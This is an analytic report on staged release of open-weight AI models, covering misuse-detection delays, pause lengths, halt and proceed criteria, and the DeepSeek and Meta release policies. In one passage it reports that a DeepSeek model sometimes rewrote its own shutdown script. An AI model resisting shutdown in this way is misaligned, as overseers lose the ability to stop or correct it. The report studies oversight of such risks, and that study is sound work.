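According to OpenAI, developing a harmful use of GPT-2 took a long time, but it takes almost no time if a single prompt produces the harmful image. The time needed to carry out the harmful use also varies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cites a 2023 press release from the security company Secureworks that put ransomware dwell time (how long attackers stay inside a network before they strike) at a low of 24 hours. A fraudster who has to win a victim's trust may need months.

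Discovery and reporting add further delay. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases usually record AI incidents by the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings of the companies involved to the American securities regulator. For 865 of the incidents, the records did not give the date when the harm began, so the delay can't be calculated. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so a developer shouldn't expect to hear about misuse from the businesses where it happens.

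Nobody seems to have measured the whole delay for any type of harm. The table lists the closest evidence from the cases described earlier, with a rough judgement of what it implies.

| Harm | Nearest evidence | Time until visible |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of celebrities | Users made them from Stable Diffusion's leaked weights before the official release | Days |
| Sexual images of private people | DreamBooth made them easy a month after the weights came out, and reports to an American hotline climbed over the next two years | Months to more than a year |
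| Hacking | Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September | About two months from the rise to the warning, plus an unknown time before the rise |
| Bank fraud and money laundering | Dark-web communities first mentioned AI 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release | More than a year |
| Biological weapons | Few novices finished the core laboratory tasks in eight weeks, even with the equipment provided | Unknown, but probably many months |

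### Calculating the chance of a warning

Suppose that a model is dangerous, and let m be the median time until its misuse becomes visible. The simplest assumption is that misuse which hasn't surfaced yet is equally likely to surface on any given day. The delay then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that misuse becomes visible within a pause of length t is

1 − 0.5^(t/m).

With an illustrative median of six months, an 11-day pause would catch about 4% of dangerous models and a 264-day pause about 63%. To find the pause that gives a detection probability d, the developer can turn the formula round:

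t = m × log₂(1/(1 − d)).

The earlier example needed a detection probability of 56%, which takes 1.17 medians, or about seven months.

| Median time until visible | Caught in 11 days | Caught in 3 months | Caught in 264 days | Pause needed for 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 22% | 88% | over 99% | 5 weeks |
| 3 months | 8% | 50% | 87% | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 4% | 29% | 63% | 7 months |
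| 12 months | 2% | 16% | 39% | 14 months |

These figures assume that the developer would eventually hear about misuse of every dangerous model. If monitoring can only ever reveal a share c of those models, the chance of a warning is c times the figure in the table. The pause needed for a 56% chance of detection grows from seven months to about ten if c is 80%, and to almost two years if c is 60%. If c is 50%, no pause is long enough, because the chance of detection never exceeds 50%. The developer then has to improve the monitoring or find another source of evidence.

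### Slow starts and bursts

The exponential assumption is generous to short pauses, because it makes misuse as likely to surface on the first day as on the hundredth. People usually have to adapt the model and build something before anyone can discover it, so few cases would surface in the first weeks. Commey uses exponential delays to model how attackers and defenders obtain substitutes, and suggests the Weibull distribution as an extension. This adds a shape parameter k:

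1 − 0.5^((t/m)ᵏ).

If k is 1, this is the exponential formula. A larger k means a slower start, and a smaller k means an early rush followed by a long tail. Throughout the table, the median is six months and only the shape changes.

| Pattern | Caught in 11 days | Caught in 3 months | Caught in 264 days | Pause needed for 56% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early rush (k = 0.5) | 16% | 39% | 57% | 8.2 months |
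| Constant rate (k = 1) | 4% | 29% | 63% | 7 months |
| Slow start (k = 2) | 0.3% | 16% | 77% | 6.5 months |

The shape of the distribution hardly affects the pause needed for 56% detection, because 56% is close to the median. It matters much more for a pause of a few days, which would provide almost no evidence, rather than weak evidence, if uptake starts slowly.

Misuse can also come in bursts, for example when someone publishes a tool that makes it easy. Suppose such a tool comes out five months after a model, and half of all cases become visible within a month of the tool and half of the rest in the following month. A four-month pause would reveal none of the cases, a six-month pause would reveal half, and a seven-month pause would reveal three-quarters. The developer can't know the date in advance, but it can extend the pause if an important tool appears near the end, or build a similar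 tool itself and give it to testers at the start. Some bursts happen around scheduled events. If people would use a model for election propaganda, the developer would learn little from a pause between January and June about what they would do before a vote in November.

### GPT-2's 264 days

GPT-2's staged release lasted 264 days, but only the smallest model was public the whole time. The 774-million-parameter model, the best guide to how people would use the largest one, had been out for less than three months when OpenAI released the largest. If the median time to detect a danger is six months, a three-month pause has a 29% chance of detecting it, and detecting nothing lowers a 20% probability of danger to 15%. If OpenAI had kept the 774-million model as the newest public version for all 264 days and detected nothing, the probability would have fallen to about 8%.

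A developer that releases several sizes should therefore measure each pause from the most recent release. It can count the earlier months partly toward the pause, but only for misuse that the smaller models could already support.

### The 11 and 12 days before the Kimi weights

Many developers publish a model's weights on the day they announce it, as Commey records for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. Moonshot left a gap with its last two large models. It opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. It announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October (24 October in some reports) and promised on its Kimi blog to release the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, the date of TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

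Moonshot doesn't appear to have intended to use either interval to gather evidence about misuse. Its K3 announcement mentioned only technical work during the interval, with hosting partners and open-source maintainers, to make the rollout reliable. It didn't mention monitoring or any finding that would delay releasing the weights. The date was fixed from the start, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026) displayed a public countdown to it.

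Moonshot did make a safety argument for K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, the argument was that Moonshot had removed security-related training data and that the model was weaker than proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot knew both facts before hosted access began, so nothing users did in the next 12 days could have strengthened or weakened the argument.

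The three-month comparison does resemble a pause, since people had been using stronger hosted models all that time. If the providers of those models had published what users attempted, Moonshot could have learned something about demand. But three months without incident on any hosted service would be little evidence about downloaded weights.

Both Kimi intervals provided almost no evidence about misuse. If misuse of a dangerous model takes a median of six months to appear, 11 days without any lower a 20% probability of danger only to 19.3%. The drop should be even smaller for K3, because new users were soon turned away. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, when demand exceeded its computing capacity.

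Eleven days was still long enough for a useful test. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government testing bodies, came out on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were released, and was updated in August. K3 completed the 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June. K3 also scored higher than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, although in 41 tasks it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

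Those results suggest that releasing K3's weights would carry some marginal risk, by helping attackers somewhat more than the weights they could already download. The results could have informed the decision if Moonshot had said beforehand what result would delay the release. As far as its announcement shows, Moonshot had already decided to release the weights.

### What limits a pause

Other developers keep publishing models during a pause, so waiting longer is not always better. Commey reports that in July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well on its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A developer with a hosted model at the frontier might therefore finish a seven-month pause just as a rival publishes comparable weights. The developer's own release would then add less harm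 and less benefit, so the evidence gathered during the pause would matter less to the decision.

Early evidence also becomes less reliable during a long pause. A developer that judged in July that only large organisations could run K3 privately would have had to revise that judgement after QuantTrio compressed the model. Seven months without observed misuse may therefore include several in which the misuse was impractical, and those months are weak evidence of what will happen once it is practical.

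A stage can also hurt people. Suppose a dangerous model on hosted access would lead to two extra hospital break-ins a month. If the monitors missed them all, 14 would happen during a seven-month pause. The developer can shut down a hosted service at the first warning. But if the stage consists of published weights for a smaller model, the break-ins can continue after the warning, and a longer pause before the next model won't stop them. A developer shouldn't plan to learn about severe harm by waiting for victims.

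### Fixed dates and exposure-based pauses

A fixed end date for a pause is easy to announce and hard to manipulate. Outside testers know their deadline, hosting companies can prepare, and a developer can't quietly cut the pause short when a competitor releases something. But a fixed date doesn't account for how much people learn each day. If a service is at capacity or nobody has heard of the model, those days produce little evidence.

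An exposure-based pause ends when the developer has observed enough use. The rule of three gives a first estimate of how much is enough. If reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no misuse, they can be 95% confident that the misuse rate is below one in 10,000 conversations. If they recognise only half of the misuse they read, they need to read 60,000. At 1,000 conversations a day, the pause lasts a month in the first case and two months in the second. If the service attracts fewer users than expected, the pause lengthens automatically.

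The developer has to count use that is relevant to the risk it is studying. A million requests for cooking recipes add nothing to the evidence about hospital break-ins, so for that risk it might count only sessions in which people use the model with security tools. Heavy use also can't make up for a short pause. The total is 100,000 person-days whether 100,000 people use a model for one day or 1,000 people use it for 100 days, but only the second group has time to carry out a plan that takes six weeks. The developer can't count use of weights that people run at home, so for those it has to rely on the calendar and rough estimates.

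Reporting delays can make it seem that fewer incidents happened near the end of either kind of pause than actually did. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes a correction called nowcasting, which estimates how many recent events have not yet been recorded. Suppose about 40% of incidents normally reach the developer within a month. If the developer knows of four that happened a month ago, the true number is probably closer to ten. If it knows of none, multiplying still gives zero, so the developer should give the last month little weight.

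A pause meant to give defenders time to put protection in place needs a different measure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models the release of AI systems as a game between attackers and defenders, uses a mean time of about 63 days for software companies to fix a flaw. If repair times are exponentially distributed, companies would fix only 16% of flaws within 11 days and would need about 145 days to fix 90%. Commey warns that "calendar time can conceal a nearly empty window". In one example, defenders deploy protection once every two years on average, while attackers need an average of three months to find a substitute. A year's head start then has only an 11% chance of working, and no extension could raise that above one in nine (11.1%). Commey recommends tying such pauses to milestones like tested patches and protected systems.

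A stage meant to reveal misuse probably works best with a minimum length, a minimum amount of relevant use, and a latest date for reconsidering the plan. The developer bases the minimum length on how long the harmful use takes to build and discover. The latest date prevents a stage with few users from staying open indefinitely. If the developer reaches that date without enough use, it shouldn't publish the weights as though it had the evidence it wanted.

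### Shortening the pause

More intensive monitoring mainly shortens the time it takes to discover and report an attack. Suppose an attacker takes two weeks to obtain and adapt a model, eight weeks to develop an attack and two weeks to carry it out. Discovery then takes eight weeks and public reporting six, for a total of 26 weeks, or six months. If hospital security teams look for the attack from the first day and call the developer directly, discovery might take three weeks and reporting one, which reduces the total to 16 weeks. If that is the median, the pause needed for 56% detection falls from seven months to a little over four.

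Commissioned studies save time in another way, because nobody has to wait for an attacker to start. The developer already has the weights, so its testers can adapt the model and build attacks before the stage begins. If a study has detection probability s, monitoring has detection probability v, and they miss dangers independently, the chance that at least one gives a warning is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − v).

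If a study has a 40% chance of revealing the danger, monitoring needs only a 26% chance of revealing it to bring the total to 56%. With a median detection time of six months, that takes about 2.6 months instead of seven. If monitoring can detect only half of cases, it could never reach 56% alone, but with the study it would get there in about 6.3 months. Both estimates are optimistic if the study and the monitors share a blind spot, such as a tool that nobody has invented yet.

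Money and effort can't shorten some delays. Cells grow at their own pace, so hiring more staff can't reduce an eight-week laboratory trial to two weeks. A developer can pay testers to write a convincing fraud in an afternoon, but it can't make criminals recruit accomplices or find a way to launder the proceeds any sooner. Nor can it make victims notice the fraud faster. If bank fraudsters take 18 months to start discussing a new technology, no practical pause will show whether they eventually adopt it. For a harm that slow, the developer has to base its decision on studies and on what fraud investigators expect, and treat months without reported harm as very weak evidence of safety.

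## Writing the halt and proceed criteria

Before a stage begins, the developer should name the findings that will determine, when it ends, whether to take the next step. A halt criterion is one of these findings that stops the next step, and a proceed criterion is one that the developer must obtain before taking it.

Much of the evidence from a stage is ambiguous. Suppose the logs of a hosted model show that the users of three accounts spent a week asking about the login software hospitals use. They could be students, security staff or criminals. Before the stage, the developer's staff might have agreed that such a pattern called for a month of investigation. By the end, customers are waiting for the weights and a rival has just published a model, so the staff have a strong incentive to decide that the users were students. After a quiet stage, people also tend to forget how worried they were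 at the start. Pressure can also make a developer too cautious, as when one alarming news story leads it to withhold a model even though its own evidence supports release.

If staff can choose how to interpret results after seeing them, they are much more likely to reach a reassuring conclusion. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one measure. If staff can pick the most favourable of five independent measures, the model has a 67% chance of looking safe on at least one.

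### The parts of a usable criterion

A developer might promise to delay the release if it sees significant misuse, but two honest people could read the same logs and disagree about whether there had been any. The table shows the promise rewritten for the hospital example, in which the developer has to decide by 1 March whether to publish the 70-billion-parameter weights.

| Part | Usable version |
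|---|---|
| Measure | Groups that used the hosted model in a real attempt to break into a hospital network |
| Threshold | One group, confirmed by two investigators |
| Data source | The hosted service's logs, and weekly reports from five hospital security teams |
| Deadline | Evidence up to 15 February, with a ruling by 22 February |
| Decision-maker | The chair of the review committee, who doesn't work for the team releasing the model |
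| Action | Cancel the 1 March release and test whether the attack would have worked without filters |
| Missing data | If two security teams stop reporting, or the developer loses a week of logs, the release waits until it has filled the gap |

If monitoring catches only about 7% of such groups, as in the earlier illustrative chain, one confirmed group probably means there are several more, so a threshold of one is less strict than it may look.

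Developers are most likely to forget the last row. Without it, they can't tell whether a security team has nothing to report or has stopped sending reports.

### Why publication needs proceed criteria

A developer with only halt criteria publishes unless it finds a problem, so a stage in which nobody looked for misuse ends in publication. Suppose monitoring works in 70% of stages and, when it works, catches 80% of dangerous models. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, a developer with only halt criteria would stop 560 and publish the other 440. If a proceed criterion also required the developer to show that its monitoring had worked, it would hold back the 300 models whose monitoring failed and publish 140.

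The extra requirement would also delay 30% of safe models while the developer repaired its monitoring. These delays may not be justified when opening a hosted service to more users, since the developer can reverse that step. They are easier to justify when publishing weights.

The hospital developer might set two proceed criteria. Its monitors must find at least 12 of 20 planted test cases, and a red team using a fine-tuned version of the model must succeed in no more than three of 60 attempts to take over a simulated hospital network. The developer can calculate in advance how often a model would pass the red-team criterion. If attempts are independent, a model with a true attack success rate of 2% would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a rate of 10% would pass about 14% of the time. A developer who finds 14% too high can pay for more attempts before the stage starts.

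### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy tries to set such conditions for open weights. ChinaTechNews reports that it requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for releasing its weights, so a model cleared for DeepSeek's website doesn't automatically qualify for download. This is a sound starting point for a staged release, because DeepSeek can withdraw a hosted model but can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

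The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. It then assigns the model a level in each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that overall benchmark rankings don't affect these levels, so a model that is mediocre overall can still face the strictest conditions because of one dangerous skill.

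| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment, including tests without the hosted safeguards |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without safeguards, consideration of staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
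| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

Red-line analysis is an assessment of how close a model comes to risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网, there are five red lines across the four areas, and each depends on where people use the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do.

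程 reports that at L2, DeepSeek is supposed to prefer protective measures that still work after release. This rules out relying on a filter that runs on the company's servers. For each risk, staff must record its severity, its likelihood, how uncertain they are and why, how much the release adds to it by itself, and how much the release adds to the accumulated effect of earlier releases.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). When it publishes a model, the model card must confirm the assessment, summarise the results and give reasons for the release.

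### What DeepSeek can measure and what it has to judge

The boundary between L1 and L2 is the easiest part of the policy to measure, since anyone can run the same test on both models. The exploit scores that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro show how this might work. The released model scored 81.0%, below the 85.7% that Moonshot measured for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so it would be L1 on that test alone. The version trained with cyberattack material left in scored 90.5% and could have been L2 or higher, so the decision to remove that material might have moved the model across the boundary.

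Even here, DeepSeek has to choose the tests and decide what to do when they disagree. Small differences in scores are also unreliable. If one model solves 62% of 200 tasks and another solves 60% of a different 200, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the two-point lead could easily be due to chance. A cautious rule would treat a model as L2 unless it is clearly below the strongest open model.

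The levels also leave out what a model tends to do. Concordia AI's results would probably put DeepSeek V4 Pro at L1 throughout, even though the model sometimes rewrote its own shutdown script. DeepSeek does plan to assess whether a model is inclined to use its abilities, and 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the policy distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that tends to. But the three levels rank ability, so a reviewer would need to know separately how much shutdown resistance DeepSeek would accept.

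The comparison also leaves out the cost of running each model. A model slightly weaker than the strongest open one counts as L1 even if it runs on a laptop and the stronger one needs 64 processors. The weaker model could still give many more people a dangerous ability.

At L3, almost everything depends on the safety margin. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish its full margin analyses. 程 asks how the company will quantify the margin.

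One answer is to require the upper end of a confidence interval to stay below the red line. Suppose the line is a 20% success rate at taking over a simulated network, and the model succeeds in six of 60 attempts. The measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches about 20%, which leaves no margin. With 20 successes in 200 attempts, the measured rate is the same, but the upper end is about 15%. This method accounts only for chance, so DeepSeek would still have to judge how much better a real attacker might do than its testers.

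The duty to consider staged release at L2 is weak, because a committee can satisfy it with a brief discussion. It would be stronger if the committee had to record either a plan for the stages or its reason for skipping them. None of the conditions that press accounts describe depends on how people use the model during a stage, so if DeepSeek chose a staged release, it would have to write criteria for the stages.

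### When the reference models improve

A model's level can fall even if the model doesn't change. For example, a model that scores 50% on a hacking test is L2 if the strongest open model scores 40% and the best closed model scores 60%. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 55%, the first model becomes L1, and DeepSeek can publish it without the committee's approval.

This is correct in terms of marginal risk, because attackers can now download something better. But the rule doesn't limit the total of many small increases, since DeepSeek's own releases can become the reference for its next model. Recording the accumulated effect at least makes staff look at that total. The red lines are meant to stay fixed, but the policy doesn't require red-line analysis for L1 models.

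Other developers use fixed baselines, so their comparisons can't drift. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of 12 developers, quotes OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical risk, which is based on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Fixed baselines ignore substitutes, however, so a new model might far exceed the 2021 baseline and still add nothing to what people can already download.

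A developer can use both kinds of comparison by publishing only if the new model adds little to the best available weights and also stays below a fixed ceiling, such as a 20% success rate on the hospital network. A rival's release could then lower the estimated marginal risk, but the ceiling would stay the same. The developer should date its list of reference models, update it just before the decision, and keep both versions so that reviewers can see whether the model or the competition changed.

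### Meta and the other developers

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes instead of a ranking against rivals. Staff and outside experts work out scenarios that could lead to each outcome, then judge whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one of them. Meta also evaluates a reference class of comparable models, but it has no fixed set of tests. It picks tests based on a model's abilities and the latest research. This lets it keep up with new dangers but makes it harder for outsiders to predict what result would stop a release.

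Meta's framework is more explicit than DeepSeek's policy about one kind of stage, the release of a new, more capable model to a limited percentage of users. Meta does a preliminary assessment before this stage. If the assessment shows materially more risk than earlier ones did, Meta must put sufficient protections in place before continuing. Its public report on the eventual release must include what it learned from earlier deployments. Meta also promises to update the report when a hosted model becomes an open release. People can learn about the change in risk from the update, whereas DeepSeek's separate approval could prevent that change.

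Nine of the 12 policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Most developers commit to stopping if a dangerous ability appears before they have adequate protections. These commitments suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, because the developer of a hosted model can meet them with filters and account checks. An open-weight developer should count protections as adequate only if they still work after someone downloads the weights and does some hostile fine-tuning.

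Few of the policies rely mainly on numbers. xAI and Magic emphasise quantitative benchmarks, but Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds, which it defends as more flexible while the science is young. That is a reasonable argument, since an arbitrary number can be precise but wrong. Qualitative judgments can still follow a fixed procedure. For example, a developer could name five experts before the stage, show them the evidence without saying which answer the company wants, and stop the release if two of them conclude that novices would get meaningful help.

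### Looking at the results more than once

Researchers running clinical trials face a similar problem, because they watch the results accumulate and may want to stop early. If a treatment does nothing, a standard statistical test might have a 5% chance of wrongly finding an effect when the researchers check the results once, and each additional check raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
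|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

Five independent tests would give a 23% chance. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones.

Trial statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Under the Pocock method, a trial with five looks uses a cutoff of about 1.6% at each one, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming method makes early stopping very difficult and leaves the final cutoff at about 4%.

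For a weight release, limiting wrongful publication matters more than limiting the overall error rate, because publication can't be undone, whereas a wrongful halt only delays the release. If a developer checks its proceed criterion every week and publishes the first time the model passes, a dangerous model gets many chances to pass by luck. The developer can therefore check its halt criteria as often as it likes, but it should check its proceed criterion only once, on a date set beforehand. If it wants the option of publishing early, it should set a stricter criterion for the early date.

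Checking often for trouble still produces some false alarms. In the earlier table of hospital indicators, nine or more break-ins would occur by chance in about 2% of months, which adds up to about 12% over six months. That rate is tolerable because an alarm only leads to some questions for investigators. If an alarm meant cancelling the release, the developer might want a higher threshold or a quick second check.

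Repeating a failed study creates the same problem. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a red-team test. If the developer tests it three times, making only trivial changes between tests, it has about a 49% chance of passing at least once. DeepSeek's option of switching to another version is reasonable when the new version is safer. But the developer should report every attempt and use fresh test tasks that the people who changed the model haven't seen.

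### Independent monitoring committees

Many large clinical trials have an independent committee of doctors and statisticians that examines the interim results, which the sponsor usually doesn't see. The members have no financial stake in the treatment. They follow a written charter and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says that the company may invite outside experts when necessary. A committee like this knows the model well and can act quickly, but some of its members have spent months working towards the release they are judging. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those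 that manage releases, which protects the evaluation results more than the committee's decision.

Meta concentrates the decision further. Its Chief AI Officer oversees the whole evaluation process and can approve deployment, with support from a Director of Alignment and Risk and oversight from the board of directors. This makes responsibility clear, but it also lets the executive who supervises the search for problems decide that they don't matter enough to stop deployment.

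An independent release committee could be as small as three people. Monitors and red teams would send their results directly to the committee. Until the decision date, the release team would see only the committee's recommendation. The members' contract would fix their fees and prevent the developer from dismissing them during the stage. The neutral board proposed earlier for choosing testers could also do this job if it had the technical knowledge and could meet at short notice.

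Clinical trials are an imperfect model for staged releases. Trial investigators know how many patients took the drug and can compare them with a control group, but a developer doesn't know how many people are running its weights and can't observe what would have happened if it had withheld them. Attackers also hide what they do and may wait until the stage is over to act, whereas patients don't usually try to hide side effects. Investigators can record hundreds of heart attacks before reaching a conclusion, but a release committee might see only one serious incident, and it would be foolish to wait for statistical significance before acting on it. The committee's recommendation is also harder to enforce, because most AI developers can publish weights whenever they choose, while a drug company needs a regulator's approval to sell its product.

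### Criteria that can never fire

Some halt criteria sound strict but would almost never stop a release. Suppose 20 groups are misusing a model and the developer has a 6.7% chance of hearing about each one. A criterion that requires one confirmed group would halt the release about 75% of the time. Requiring three groups would lower that to about 15%, and requiring ten would lower it to practically zero. The developer can do this calculation in a few minutes and should include the result beside the criterion.

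Wording can have the same effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes an earlier version of Meta's framework, whose criterion was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. A model would almost never meet that criterion if a comparable model or a determined team of experts could enable the same scenario. The newer wording, "substantially contribute", covers far more cases.

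The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so that they always have a threshold ahead of them. They still have to choose a threshold that a dangerous model could plausibly reach and that their tests could detect.

Proceed criteria can fail in the opposite way, by being too easy to meet. Nearly any model, including a very dangerous one, would meet the criterion "no evidence of catastrophic misuse after two weeks."

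### Moving a threshold after the stage begins

A developer sometimes has a good reason to change a criterion. For example, the test behind a threshold may turn out to be faulty, like OpenAI's early test of laboratory protocols for gpt-oss.

It is safest to correct a criterion before anyone involved has seen the results. If someone involved has already seen them, a person who hasn't can decide whether the correction is justified. The developer should then report the outcome under both the old criterion and the new one. If the model passes under both, the change hardly matters. If it passes only under the new one, the release should wait for the committee's approval.

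Outsiders also need a copy of the original. DeepSeek's policy was gone from its website the day after it appeared, and 观察者网 relied on copies that social media users had saved. The removal might have an innocent explanation, but without those copies nobody outside the company could compare a later version with the first.

Publishing every detail of the criteria can help attackers stay just below a threshold. A developer can instead publish the general criteria and give the exact figures to an outside body. It can also publish a cryptographic hash of the full document before the decision and release the document afterward. The hash is a short code that would no longer match the document if anyone had changed a word.

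Changes to long-standing policies deserve the same attention. In its earlier framework, Meta said it would "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. The matching sentence in the second version omits those words and refers to a table of measures. Anyone relying on the old promise has to compare the tables to find out whether it has changed.

### Overrides

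Sooner or later, an executive will want to publish a model that has met a halt criterion. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary safety promises when they conflict with commercial interests, and leaving overrides out of the policy won't prevent them.

The developer can make overrides slow and visible. It could require a named executive to sign a statement of reasons, publish it with the committee's objections, and wait 14 days before releasing the weights. The wait gives employees, customers and governments time to respond before the release. Nobody should need permission to stop a release.

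Employees are often the first to know about a secret override. Meta says it is developing a procedure for staff to anonymously report breaches of its framework, with protection against retaliation. Those reports go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so an employee worried about a decision by either executive might prefer to report it elsewhere.

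California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a criterion in that framework is harder to ignore than one in an internal memo. But the law also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the criteria vague, because vague criteria are hard to violate. Regulators could counter this by requiring measurable thresholds, as the European code does.

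### Harms that nobody listed

A list of criteria covers only the harms its writers thought of. Criteria written for Stable Diffusion in the summer of 2022 might have covered fake images of politicians but not those of private people, which DreamBooth soon made easy to produce. DeepSeek's four areas also leave gaps. Its manipulation category concerns large populations and powerful decision-makers, so a wave of ordinary fraud against individuals might not fit any of the four.

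Besides writing a list of criteria, the developer can give a few named people the power to halt the next step for any serious harm, including one that no criterion mentions. This brings back some of the discretion that written criteria were supposed to remove, but only the discretion to postpone publication. The people who hold this power can't use it to excuse a failed proceed criterion.

A company that has decided to sell only hosted access could still abuse the power to halt a release, citing unspecified safety concerns for years while claiming that it plans to publish the weights. Requiring published reasons for a halt would make this harder. The person who orders the halt might have five days to explain what they found and what evidence would settle the question. The halt could then expire after 30 days unless the committee renews it or turns the concern into a new criterion. If an explanation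 would teach attackers how to cause the harm, the developer could publish only a summary and give the committee the details.

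## Weighing what a stage teaches against the cost of delay

A stage can meet all its criteria and still not be worth running. While it lasts, people who would have used the published weights go without them, and some turn to a rival's model. The developer has to weigh that loss against the value of information, which is how much seeing the evidence first improves its decision on average.

### What one stage is worth

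Suppose publishing a safe model is worth 1 unit, publishing a dangerous one is worth −9, and withholding either is worth 0. If the chance of danger is 20%, publishing now is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, so the developer withholds the model and gets 0.

A perfect test would let the developer publish whenever the model was safe, which is 80% of the time. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.8, and no stage can be worth more.

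Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that publishing it gains 1 if it is safe and loses 9 if it is dangerous, while withholding it is worth 0. Without a stage, the developer would do better to withhold the model. A stage that detects 90% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms would let the developer publish a dangerous model only 2% of the time, so the stage is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.62. If the stage detected only 10% of dangerous models, publishing after it found no danger would be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.18 × 9 = −0.82. The developer would then do better to withhold the model whatever the stage found, so the stage would be worth nothing even if it cost nothing to run.

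Now suppose the stage takes six months, and by then publishing a safe model is worth only 0.7, because rivals have published similar models and some users have stopped waiting. The stage with 90% detection is worth 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.38.

The table compares this developer with one who starts at a 5% chance of danger and would publish immediately if there were no stage.

| Chance of danger | Best choice without a stage | Six-month stage, 90% detection | Six-month stage, 10% detection |
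|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 (withhold) | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.50 (publish) | 0.62 | 0.26 |

The developer at 5% gains 0.12 from the good stage and loses 0.24 from the weak one. The weak stage catches some dangerous models, but it would be worth running only if the delay reduced a safe model's value by less than about 5%.

Delay also raises the standard of evidence needed for release. When a safe release is worth only 0.7, the release threshold falls from 10% to about 7%, and the developer who starts with a 20% probability of danger needs a detection probability of 69%, up from 56%. This assumes that a dangerous release would still do as much harm as before. If rivals' models have also cut the marginal harm by 30%, the threshold stays at 10% and the good stage is worth 0.43.

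The developer also has to subtract the harm people suffer during the stage. If a dangerous model would do 1 unit of harm while the developer hosted it, the expected harm is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the good stage is worth 0.18 instead of 0.38. If the model would do more than 1.9 units of harm, the developer should not run the stage. A monitor that usually warns the developer halfway through would cut the expected harm to about 0.11, because the developer could close the service then.

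*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does similar accounting for pauses in AI development. It separately counts the danger people face while researchers are learning and the future danger that the learning removes. It also finds that learning early protects people for longer, but the knowledge loses value as models advance.

### Option value

Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed when to develop land that nobody could later restore, and Claude Henry published a paper on the same "irreversibility effect".

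Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. A planner who leaves the land alone now can choose again later, after learning what development and preservation are worth. The option value is the gain from choosing after that uncertainty is gone:

E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

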